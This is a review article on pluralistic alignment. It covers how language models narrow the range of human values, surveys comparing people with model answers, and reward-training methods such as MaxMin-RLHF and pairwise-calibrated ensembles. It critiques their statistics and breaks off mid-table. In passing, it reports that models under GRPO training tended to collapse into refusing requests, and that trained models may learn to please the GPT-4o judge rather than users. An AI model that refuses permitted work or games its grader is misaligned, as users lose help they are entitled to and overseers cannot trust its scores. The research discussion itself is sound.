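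*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models fail to recover the structure of human disagreement even with step-by-step reasoning. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared leading models with a human panel on 24 pairs of data visualisations. The models were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 of the pairs, while a well-calibrated predictor would have been more certain on about 11.

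Results are better when models can express doubt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "unknown" or "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and the models were less certain on questions where three human annotators disagreed.

Comparing AI judges with a combined human label can also make them look better than people on disputed items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of how well programmers' notes explain the reason for a code change. On disputed notes, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six human ratings was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.40. But a median varies less than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57. When they used one group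 of people to select the disputed notes and another to score them, GPT-4's lead almost disappeared.

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on the same disputed notes, below the human figure of 0.57. Across all the notes, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, well below the human figure of 0.78.

Disagreement between models may be more informative than one model's confidence. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models classify the same texts. The models disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the three researchers. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the humans and between humans and models, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguity.

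Nakamura and colleagues propose sending the texts on which models disagree to human reviewers. This could find many ambiguous cases cheaply, but it would miss texts on which the models agree and a minority of people see something different. Three doctoral students from one university are too few to show how often that happens.

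## A five-country survey and the answers of 21 language models

Annotators can only choose between the answers they see. If a language model writes all of those answers and they express similar values, some preferences will be missing from the data before anyone takes a vote or fits a reward model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested for this by comparing the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 language models. The researchers, most of them at Meta, also released Community Alignment, a preference dataset designed to avoid the problem.

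### Two value dimensions and four answers

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or a gift idea, and chose the best of four answers to each.

About 70% of the prompts concerned one of two value dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of values in many countries:

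- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual autonomy and are more open to social change.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise the environment, equality for women and gay people, and having a say in decisions.

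Each prompt had four answers, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked one answer for each end of a dimension and one balanced answer, and the fourth was the model's ordinary reply. For "Help me talk to my mom", the traditional answer recommends obedience and gratitude, the secular-rational one treats the conversation as a problem to analyse, and the balanced one recommends being honest while respecting her boundaries.

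A traditional choice scores 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. A person's score is the average over the relevant prompts. The other dimension is scored the same way, from survival (0) to self-expression (1). The main analysis leaves out all cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply.

### How 41% of people matched the models

The 21 models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the balanced answer that people had seen and judged which end of the dimension the reply was closer to than that answer was. On the answers the researchers had labeled by hand, its judgments matched their labels 80% to 84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% for the survival dimension.

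In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Among the people surveyed, 41% scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model, so the people whose preferences the models missed were a majority of the sample.

The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

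People and models were scored slightly differently. The judge almost always had to pick a side, so a model that was slightly more secular than the balanced answer every time would score 1. A person who always chose the balanced answer would score 0.5.

Each person's score is also based on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if evenly divided. Americans chose the ordinary Llama reply 61% of the time, which leaves fewer than three choices per dimension. People in India chose it only 35% of the time, which leaves between four and five.

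With so few choices, chance alone could produce a similar result. If everyone picked at random among the three value-based answers, three times on each dimension, about 55% of people would still fall clearly on one side of both dimensions, spread equally over the four combinations. If the models' lowest scores were just under 0.5, 40% of these random choosers would count as matching the models. The 41% figure is therefore good evidence that the models lean one way, but weak evidence that people hold stable values that the models miss. A better test would be whether people who chose traditional answers to some prompts also chose them for others.

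Leaving out the ordinary Llama reply also removes the most popular option in several countries. People chose it more often than the other three answers combined in the United States (61%), Italy (53%) and France (51%). When the researchers included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still fell on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

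Participants may have preferred the ordinary reply for reasons other than its values. When the user writes "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", the ordinary reply just agrees to chat, while the traditional one praises diligence and hard work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on qualities other than their values.

### No votes for an answer nobody sees

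Suppose 60% of users would prefer a religious reply to "I'm struggling with a loss", but a model writes four secular replies for annotators to compare. Their votes might show which reply is warmest or clearest, but not that most of them wanted a religious one. Keeping every annotator's label or using a distributional reward model would not help, because no comparison in the data includes a religious reply.

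People who build preference datasets usually sample the candidate answers independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four such answers included at least one expressing a given value. On average, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably increase the variety of values expressed.

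Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. To do this, they asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without saying which values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

GPT-4o's replies to the user who is procrastinating show the difference. Four independent replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. When GPT-4o wrote four replies together, one suggested talking through the task and another suggested working on it for just five minutes.

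Independent sampling would need about 23 answers to reach the same 60% coverage. This estimate assumes that every answer has the same chance of being traditional, about 4% given 15% coverage in sets of four.

### Four training methods with the same preference

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a limited set of candidate responses prevents a model from learning a preference. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with participants from many countries, and had GPT-4o choose the candidate that best expressed a particular value. Because every label reflected the same preference, any failure to learn it could not come from combining conflicting views.

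They tried four methods on two Llama models:

- Prompting gives the model ten chosen answers as examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. Here it rewarded answers that the judge preferred to one of the candidates.

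The table shows how often the judge considered the adapted 70-billion-parameter model's answers closer to the target value than the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Target value and method | Independent answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, prompting | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional, supervised | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
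| Traditional, DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival, prompting | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival, supervised | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival, DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival, GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Four varied answers from one model were more useful than answers from 21 different models. The gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where the three fine-tuning methods reached 55% to 70%. Prompting the smaller Llama model towards survival values worked worse with negatively correlated answers (43%) than with the original PRISM answers (49%).

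The training settings may explain part of the GRPO result for survival values. The researchers made the penalty for drifting from the starting model eight times as strong with the ordinary candidates, because the models otherwise tended to collapse into refusing requests. But for traditional values, the penalty was the same for both sets of answers from one model, and negatively correlated answers still raised the win rate from 61.6% to 79.4%.

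GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so a model could do well by learning what GPT-4o rates highly. Some models trained towards survival values began an answer about organic food with "From an economic perspective", which may score better with GPT-4o than with a user. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence for the remedy, which they tested only on these two dimensions, weaker than their evidence that ordinary sampling fails.

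### One peak near "balanced"

People's overall scores in the survey had a single peak, near "balanced", although many people scored far from it. The claim that minority views are erased usually assumes that opinions form separate clusters. The distributions looked similar in all five countries, which the researchers suspect is because the prompts were about everyday matters and not politics. On this evidence, the models' answers were off-centre and narrow, but they did not leave out a separate cluster of opinion.

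Averaging each person's choices could hide sharp disagreement about individual prompts. Suppose that on every prompt, half of people choose the traditional answer, half choose the secular-rational one, and nobody chooses the balanced one. If the people on each side change from prompt to prompt, most will have a mixture of choices and an average near the middle. If each person usually takes the same side, the averages will form two peaks. The table shows the scores after four choices, assuming that people in the second case choose their usual side 90% of the time.

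| Who is on each side | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people for each prompt | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| Two lasting camps of equal size | 33% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 33% |

The survey's single peak therefore rules out two large camps that consistently choose opposite ends of a dimension, but people could still split into camps on a particular prompt or over something other than these dimensions. A small camp could also go unnoticed. If a tenth of people chose the traditional answer 80% of the time and everyone else chose at random, the scores after three choices would still have only one peak.

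The average also gives the same score to someone who always wants a balanced answer and someone who wants traditional advice about family and secular advice about work. A chatbot that gave both people balanced answers would suit only the first.

Researchers can use Community Alignment to examine single prompts. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had at most five annotators per pair. Ten annotators are enough to reveal an even split, but a group of ten would miss a 10% minority entirely about 35% of the time. Researchers can also check whether the same people keep dissenting, because the dataset records who made each choice and half of the annotators completed at least 26 conversations.

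The annotators are less representative than the survey's participants. All of them had to know some English, and people with little formal education were hard to recruit. In France, half of the annotators had at least begun a graduate degree. The researchers built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

### Whether newer models match a population

Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of answers to models' default behaviour, not to a lack of knowledge about other values. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a similar gap when they asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from a given country. The models' answer probabilities were much more concentrated than people's answers, with an average entropy of 0.17 to 0.51 compared with 0.77. When the same models estimated what percentage of people in that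 country would choose each option, the average entropy was 0.83 to 0.87, slightly higher than that of people's actual answers. The option with the highest estimated percentage differed from the model's own most likely answer on 37% of questions.

A model's answers can be widely spread without being accurate. One model's stated percentages matched the answers from Mongolia better than those from almost any other country, although the model was trained on hardly any Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues point out that Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so an uninformed guess would also match them well.

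da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4. They had the models answer four World Values Survey questions as members of up to 687 groups, defined by characteristics such as country, age and education, and measured three things:

- Accuracy is how close the model's distribution of answers is to each group's real distribution.
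- Adaptability is how close the amount of variation between groups is to the real amount.
- Structure is whether the groups that differ most in the model's answers are the ones that differ most in reality.

Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of asking, the median accuracy score was 0.83 out of 1, but the median structure score was 0.06. Predicting the same average distribution for every group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. A model can therefore score high on accuracy by describing the average person and ignoring every group difference. Sampling error in the human data would also lower the structure score and may explain some of the shortfall.

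The researchers combine the three measures by multiplying them and taking the cube root. A model with an accuracy of 0.83, adaptability of 0.5 and structure of 0.06 would score 0.29, while a simple average would give it 0.46. Fine-tuning models on Mexican survey data brought their average answers closer to the Mexican average but slightly lowered their combined scores within Mexico.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions for 40 countries. The models were better at placing countries than at tracking how the countries' values had changed. But a model can place a country correctly and still miss the variation within it, where Zhang and colleagues found most of the disagreement.

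Both language models and conventional statistical models can make predictions that vary less than people's real views. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's predictions of people's views on vaccines had only about a quarter of the real variance, and a conventional statistical model given the same information also produced too little variance. A model given only each person's group minimises its squared error by predicting the group's average for every member, which removes all the variation within the group.

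Safety training does not consistently narrow models' answers either. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared models with versions whose safety training had been undone. Undoing it raised the ratio of predicted to real variance from 0.85 to 0.90 for OpenAI's gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 for Google's Gemma 3. Preference collapse during training is therefore not enough to explain narrow answers.

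A small amount of human data can help. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers from 74 of the 1,466 people in a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation. They then compared the real and predicted distributions of how well the remaining people told true claims from false ones. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was 0.17 for the best fine-tuned version and 0.72 for a model that was only given each person's profile and asked for all the answers at once. But the correlation between individuals' real and predicted scores was only 0.37, and the model represented some demographic groups less well than others.

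## Training with several rewards in MaxMin-RLHF and later methods

Even if annotators see answers that express different values, a single reward model merges their preferences into one score per answer. Several methods fit more than one reward instead. They differ in how they separate the annotators' views and in whether users get one chatbot or several.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, find groups of like-minded annotators and train one language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The data must record who made each comparison, but not the annotators' backgrounds. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the method then works as follows:

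1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to its own annotators' choices, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Calculate the average reward that each group gets from the current language model.
5. Train the language model briefly on the reward of the group with the lowest average, then return to step 4.

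Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to separate data that come from several unknown sources. Suppose an annotator makes three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.108, so the annotator joins the first model's group.

Steps 4 and 5 look for the policy that solves

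$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where r_u is group *u*'s reward and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, π₀.

### The "impossibility" theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the gap between the reward a group would get from its own best policy and the reward it gets from a policy trained on everyone's pooled preferences. For group *u*, they state that

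$$\text{gap}_u\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

Here η_u is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinct its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The constants λ and D depend on how the reward model represents answers, and L depends on the policies. The guaranteed gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinct and shrinks as its share rises.

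To see why, suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that chooses answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the other 20% to a group that chooses it 40% of the time. A pooled reward model learns the weighted average, 80%, which is 10 percentage points from the majority's rate and 40 from the minority's. The rest of the proof shows that different choice probabilities require different rewards, that different rewards have different best policies, and that a group loses reward under any policy other than its best one.

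In practice, the guaranteed gap is close to zero, because L is 1 divided by the lowest probability that the policies give to any answer, and a language model gives almost no probability to most individual long answers. The published formula is also too strong, because the proof squares the distance between reward parameters but leaves ε(1 − η_u) unsquared. In the example, squaring that term reduces it from 0.4 to 0.16.

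"Impossibility" also suggests a contrast with MaxMin-RLHF that the theorem does not establish. MaxMin-RLHF also trains a single policy, which cannot be best for two groups whose best policies differ. It changes how the shortfall is divided between the groups but does not remove it. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, and answer B is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority. Without a drift penalty, the MaxMin policy gives each answer half the time, so both groups get 0.5, although each would get 1 from its own best policy.

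### How a small cluster can set the policy

The MaxMin policy in this example gives each answer half the time whether the minority makes up 40% of people or 1%, because the rule ignores group size but not how strongly each group feels. If A were worth −9 to the minority instead of 0, the policy would give A only one time in 11, and both groups would receive an average reward of about 0.09. A 1% cluster with extreme scores could therefore limit the other 99% to their preferred answer about 9% of the time, and annotators who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate.

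The rule also depends on how high each group's scores are, which comparisons cannot determine. Subtracting 5 from all of one group's scores would not change any of its predicted choices, but it could make that group count as the worst off throughout training. Developers therefore need some way to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

Careless annotators can also undermine the max-min rule. If people who click at random form a cluster, the reward learned from their choices will be almost the same for every answer. If that cluster has the lowest average reward, no change to the language model would raise that average much, and the rule would do little to improve the model for anyone else.

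### Tests with simulated majorities and minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained the small language model GPT-2 to write film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short, though this conflict was easy to settle because the two preferences are compatible.

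They then tested more directly opposed preferences on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 played the annotators, with instructions such as to choose the friendlier answer or the unfriendlier one. When half the users wanted answers for schoolchildren and half wanted answers for PhD students, a pooled reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was twice as large as the second, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, about the same as guessing, and at ten to one it was 42%.

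The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when judging by each group's preference. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was larger in the unequal data, and the second for the other group.

| Opposed preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| For schoolchildren / for PhD students | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
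| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

In all three cases, MaxMin-RLHF beat the ten-to-one pooled reward by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group. But the paper describes fitting its reward models to equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, MaxMin-RLHF gained 2 to 8 points for the second group and 1 to 2 for the first. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone would typically move a win rate by about 7 points.

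Some of MaxMin-RLHF's gains must also come from improving something that both simulated groups liked, because the two groups' win rates add up to between 110% and 118%. If the groups wanted exactly opposite things, every win for one would be a loss for the other, and the two rates would add up to 100%.

The clustering step sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds. Real annotators would be harder to sort, because few of them follow a single written instruction. If their opinions spread widely around a single center, the method will still divide them into as many groups as the developer asked for.

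### Minorities of 1% to 20%

Each reward model in MaxMin-RLHF learns only from its own group's comparisons, so a small group's model is unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes. They found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it roughly as well as the majority.

Their alternative assumes that groups share some preferences, such as a liking for correct answers. The reward model learns a layer of common traits from everyone's comparisons, and each group has its own weights for combining them. A small group's data then has to determine only a few weights, not a whole reward model. Training still optimizes the language model for the worst-off group.

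Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated groups on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment but also about brevity. For mathematics, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority preferred short solutions and the minority preferred detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks, where higher is better.

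| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF was better for minorities of up to 10% on both tasks, but worse on mathematics when the minority was 15% or 20%. The mathematics results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and SharedRep-RLHF's score tended to fall as it got more data from the minority. Differences between training runs may explain part of this, so the film review results are more convincing.

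Even there, SharedRep-RLHF did not reach the 0.808 that the minority got from a MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards. Both tasks also favour the method, because the researchers gave the groups a shared preference. SharedRep-RLHF claims that the error in every group's reward shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This cannot hold for arbitrarily small groups, because if a group contributed no comparisons, its weights could be anything, however much data the others supplied.

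### Rewards that divide as the annotators did

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups and annotator identities. They train a set of reward functions, called an ensemble, and ask only that it divide on each pair of answers in the same proportion as the annotators. They call this property pairwise calibration. If *p* is the share of annotators who prefer answer A and reward *j* has weight α_j, the error is the average over all pairs of

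$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(A)>r_j(B)\big]-p\Big)^2$$

where the term in bold is 1 if reward *j* scores A higher and 0 if not. Suppose five rewards have equal weight and rank three pairs as follows:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | A | A | A |
| Reward 2 | A | A | A |
| Reward 3 | A | B | A |
| Reward 4 | B | A | A |
| Reward 5 | B | A | B |
| Rewards choosing A | 60% | 80% | 80% |
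| Annotators choosing A | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The ensemble matches the 60–40 and 80–20 splits exactly. On the third pair it is off by 10 points, a squared error of 0.01, so its average squared error is about 0.003. A single reward that always matched the majority's choice would predict a 100% share for A on every pair, for an average squared error of about 0.097.

In theory, a fairly small ensemble of rewards can closely match the population's vote shares. If each annotator ranks answers consistently, the preferences of *k* randomly chosen annotators match those shares with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards would bring the error down to 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but they also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable, even for a single prompt. In practice, they train the rewards one at a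 time, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and then adjust the weights.

They trained eight rewards on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible single reward on prompts held out from training, and the improvement levelled off at around six rewards.

Beating the single reward is easy on some of the datasets, because it has to predict unanimity on every pair. Two equally weighted rewards that always rank answers in opposite orders would predict a 50–50 split every time, and their average squared error would be lower than the best single reward's by 0.75 minus the average majority share. On MultiPref that share is 63%, so this uninformative ensemble's error would be lower by 0.12. Its error would be higher on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where the average majority share is 84%, so the improvement there is better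 evidence. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have been harder to beat, because it can predict a 60–40 split by itself.

A calibrated ensemble may also lack a reward that represents a consistent minority. Suppose the same 40% of annotators prefer B on two pairs. Rewards 4 and 5 could score B higher on both pairs, but the ensemble would be just as well calibrated if they scored B higher only on the first pair and rewards 1 and 2 did so only on the second. Then no reward would match the 40% on both pairs. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot infer the true mixture of preferences from vote shares, and they aim only to match the shares.

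Each reward is meant to train its own policy. A system could then show users several answers, combine them into one, let users pick a policy, or choose a policy at random according to its weight. Random choice would preserve variety across many conversations, but as in the college-aid example, the people who need an answer might not be the ones who get it. The researchers used each reward to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not fine-tune the policies.

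Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outlying rewards, which might represent extreme views, with a limited loss of calibration. Their guarantee covers only rewards that disagree with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible reward does. On MultiPref, the best reward would disagree 37% of the time, and one that always opposed the majority would disagree 63% of the time. Since 63% is less than twice 37%, no reward there could count as an outlier, and the guarantee is of little use on such divided data. Where the guarantee does apply, the method identifies outliers by their distance from common opinion, and a harmless minority view can be as distant as a dangerous one.

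### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reward model to individuals by giving it a second input, *z*, a list of numbers that summarises a person's preferences. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025), which adapts the method for comparison, describes a language model that converts several of the person's earlier comparisons into numbers and a network, called an encoder, that combines them into a mean and a variance for *z*. The variance measures the remaining uncertainty about the person's preferences.

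The reward model then predicts choices with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, except that each answer's score also depends on *z*. The training objective favours accurate predictions and penalises the encoder for moving *z* far from a prior, the distribution of *z* before any choices are observed. If some users like detailed answers and others like short ones, the model can score the same answer differently for each user. The model needs several choices from each annotator and each new user, but no demographic information.

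A few choices may not be enough to identify a user with a minority preference. Suppose 80% of users prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer short ones, and everyone follows their preference 80% of the time. A user who picks the detailed answer in two of three comparisons has a 94% chance of belonging to the larger group. A user who picks the short answer in two of three has only a 50% chance of belonging to the smaller group, and would have to pick it all three times to reach 94%. An encoder trained mostly on majority users could learn a similar bias toward the majority.

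Poddar and colleagues report that the method predicted rewards 10% to 25% better than earlier approaches, including distributional preference learning, in two language tasks with conflicting preferences. Because the encoder estimates its own uncertainty, the system can also choose the questions that would reveal most about a user, and so it needed fewer answers in simulated robot tasks.

Personal rewards can also differ in scale. If one user's fitted scores range from −1 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10, reinforcement learning would give more weight to the second user. Poddar and colleagues address this by training the reward on bounded comparisons between answers. They used these rewards to train policies for simulated robots, but their language experiments focused on reward models. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends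 the approach to a language model's policy, which learns to answer differently depending on the user's inferred type.

### Keeping every rating in one model

A developer can also keep a single model and change only how raters' disagreements are handled in its training data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that keeping every rater's judgment reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

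Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. An uncensored model had written the answers, sometimes with instructions to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models on five versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity from 0 to 1.

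| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest step | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The 53% comes from comparing 0.242 with 0.158. But averaging achieved 95% of the reduction that keeping every rating did, and the researchers say the two performed comparably. The result is therefore stronger evidence against majority voting than against averaging.

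Majority voting may have done badly because three raters choosing among five ratings often produce no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, the tie-breaking rule picks one at random, while the average rounds to 3. This would explain why the majority vote did hardly better than one random rater. The datasets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many labels as combining them, and raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so the unanimous version probably had fewer than 300 answers.

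Toxicity is also an odd measure of whether minority views survive. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard, so a method scored well by moving towards that standard, regardless of who had dissented. The study's comparison of social groups has the same problem. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which could mean that they were less toxic by anyone's standard or that GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the women's. The researchers found 85% agreement between GPT-4o-mini's scores and those of two experts on 50 answers, but they did not test whether people from each group preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings.

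### Information, cost and the number of models

| Method | Information needed about people | What developers train | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Who made each comparison; the number of groups | One reward model per group | One model for everyone |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Each annotator's group, known or estimated | One reward model with weights for each group | One model for everyone |
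| Pairwise calibration | Several votes on each pair | One reward model and one policy for each member of the ensemble | Several models |
| Variational preference learning | Several choices from each annotator and user | An encoder, a reward model and a policy | One model that adapts to each user |
| Keeping every rating | None | One model, on more labels | One model for everyone |

Of the methods with several rewards, pairwise calibration needs the least information about individuals, but it needs a separate policy for each reward, so eight rewards would mean training and storing eight policies. Variational preference learning needs only one policy, but users have to make some choices before the system can adapt to them.

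The methods also treat very small groups differently. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a cluster of 1% of annotators can determine the model everyone gets. If an ensemble ignored the same cluster, its prediction of the vote on any pair would be off by at most one percentage point, a squared error of 0.0001, so adding a reward for the cluster would barely improve calibration. Variational preference learning could serve the cluster without imposing its preferences on others, but among 1,000 annotators the encoder would have only ten people from whom to learn those preferences.

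## When a single answer is legitimate

A method can represent every cluster of opinion without settling whether a system should act on all of them. Some questions have a right answer, and some systems must choose a single action, such as leaving a post up or taking it down. Even when people's preferences differ, nearly everyone may find the same answer acceptable.

### Several acceptable answers in a Malaysian study

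*Hidden Consensus* examined how often most people accept more than one answer to a question. The researchers used a language model to turn topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts into prompts about matters such as religion, language and government. Three models each answered every prompt. For each of the 107 prompts, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked every answer as acceptable or not. This produced 321 "preference events", each containing one person's verdicts on the three answers to a prompt. Participants could accept as many answers as they liked, whereas most preference datasets make annotators pick a winner.

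On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. The researchers argue that picking one winner discards answers that also had majority support. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

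The 79% is correct, but it mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65%. If each verdict were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, 80% of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support, so the figure is not evidence that different answers appealed to people with different cultural or regional outlooks. Under a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had several answers that all three participants accepted, compared with 18% expected from independent draws.

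The researchers also report that picking a winner for each prompt distorts how popular the answers appear. Answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B received the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place. If the three answers were equally popular and every tie went to the earliest letter, A, B and C would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts by chance. A's lead may therefore come from how the researchers broke ties.

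In the same data, participants accepted the winning answer in 286 of the 321 events, or 89%. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted the winner and two also accepted an alternative, so dropping the alternative still left everyone with an acceptable answer. The 89% is inflated because the same three people chose the winner and judged it, and independent draws would give about 86%. Still, missing out on a favourite answer is a smaller loss than getting an unacceptable one, and ordinary comparisons cannot distinguish the two.

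### Three roles for annotators

Whether a developer may settle on one answer also depends on why it consulted annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts, including what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf, which gives the designers reason to comply even when they disagree.

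| Role | Who should annotate | What disagreement means | Suitable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | One label |
| Evidence about the world | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is mistaken | Usually one label |
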